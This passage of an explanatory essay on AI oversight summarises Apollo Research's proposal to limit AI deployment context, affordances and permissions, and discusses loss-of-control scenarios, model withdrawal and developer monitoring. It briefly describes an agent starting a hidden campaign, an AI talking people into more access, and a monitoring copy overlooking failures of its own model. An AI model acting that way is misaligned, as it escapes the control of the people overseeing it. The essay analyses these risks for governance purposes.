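Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation company Apollo Research, focus on what people let an AI do. They argue that nobody yet agrees on which abilities would make an AI dangerous, or at what level, so governments should start with three things they can already control. The *deployment context* is the AI's job and where it does that job. *Affordances* are the means it has to affect the world, such as an email account. *Permissions* are what it is allowed to do with those means. For example, an AI might be able to open a social media site but have permission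 only to read it.

This would work well against the agent in the opening example. A sales agent for a software firm needs to write to customers, but not to register companies or open bank accounts. Without the means to do either, it could not have taken the first steps towards its campaign, whether or not the firm had guessed what it was planning.

Chokepoint reasoning is harder to apply when a task needs a broad affordance. Stix and colleagues advise users to consider every action that an affordance could make possible, but nobody could list everything a person can do with an email account, which includes hiring a consultant, flattering an official and ordering groceries. They also warn that a more advanced AI might talk people into giving it more access.

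### What wide deployment removes

Stix and colleagues don't expect such limits to last, because an AI with more access is more useful, and a firm or an army that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. They predict that society will end up in a *state of vulnerability*, in which an advanced AI already has enough access, resources and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them without further human help. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger the loss of control.

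They conclude that most paths from there eventually lead to a loss of control. These paths are branches in a diagram, with no probabilities attached, and "eventually" can be a long time. If the chance of a trigger were 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a hundred. They also leave human disempowerment out of their classification because it is so uncertain, and their main examples of high-stakes settings are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. The argument about economic pressure still carries over, since a ministry has the same reason as a factory to give a useful AI more access.

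Wide deployment weakens control over permissions because so many organisations have to set them correctly. If a million organisations each decide what their AI may do, and one in a thousand gives it far too much freedom, that leaves a thousand openings, however careful the others are. The developer can set defaults and forbid some uses, but it can't easily tell whether a particular customer needed to let its agent open an account.

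If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it from every customer at once, so one chokepoint remains even with a million customers. Withdrawing the model becomes harder as customers come to depend on it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days when users protested, and those users had lost only a chatbot. Companies that used a model to run their payroll would lose more. If the weights are published, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, because others can run their own copies.

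The developer is also in the best position to notice failures. A bank sees one refused application and a registrar sees one rejected filing, but the developer's records may include both. To connect them, the developer would have to search across its customers' work, much of which they expect it to keep private. It would also need to understand what it found, and Markovic reports that some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read, which Hoel and Aguirre want to ban. With so many records, the developer would probably use an AI to search them, and if that AI were a copy of the one under suspicion, it might overlook the failures that mattered.
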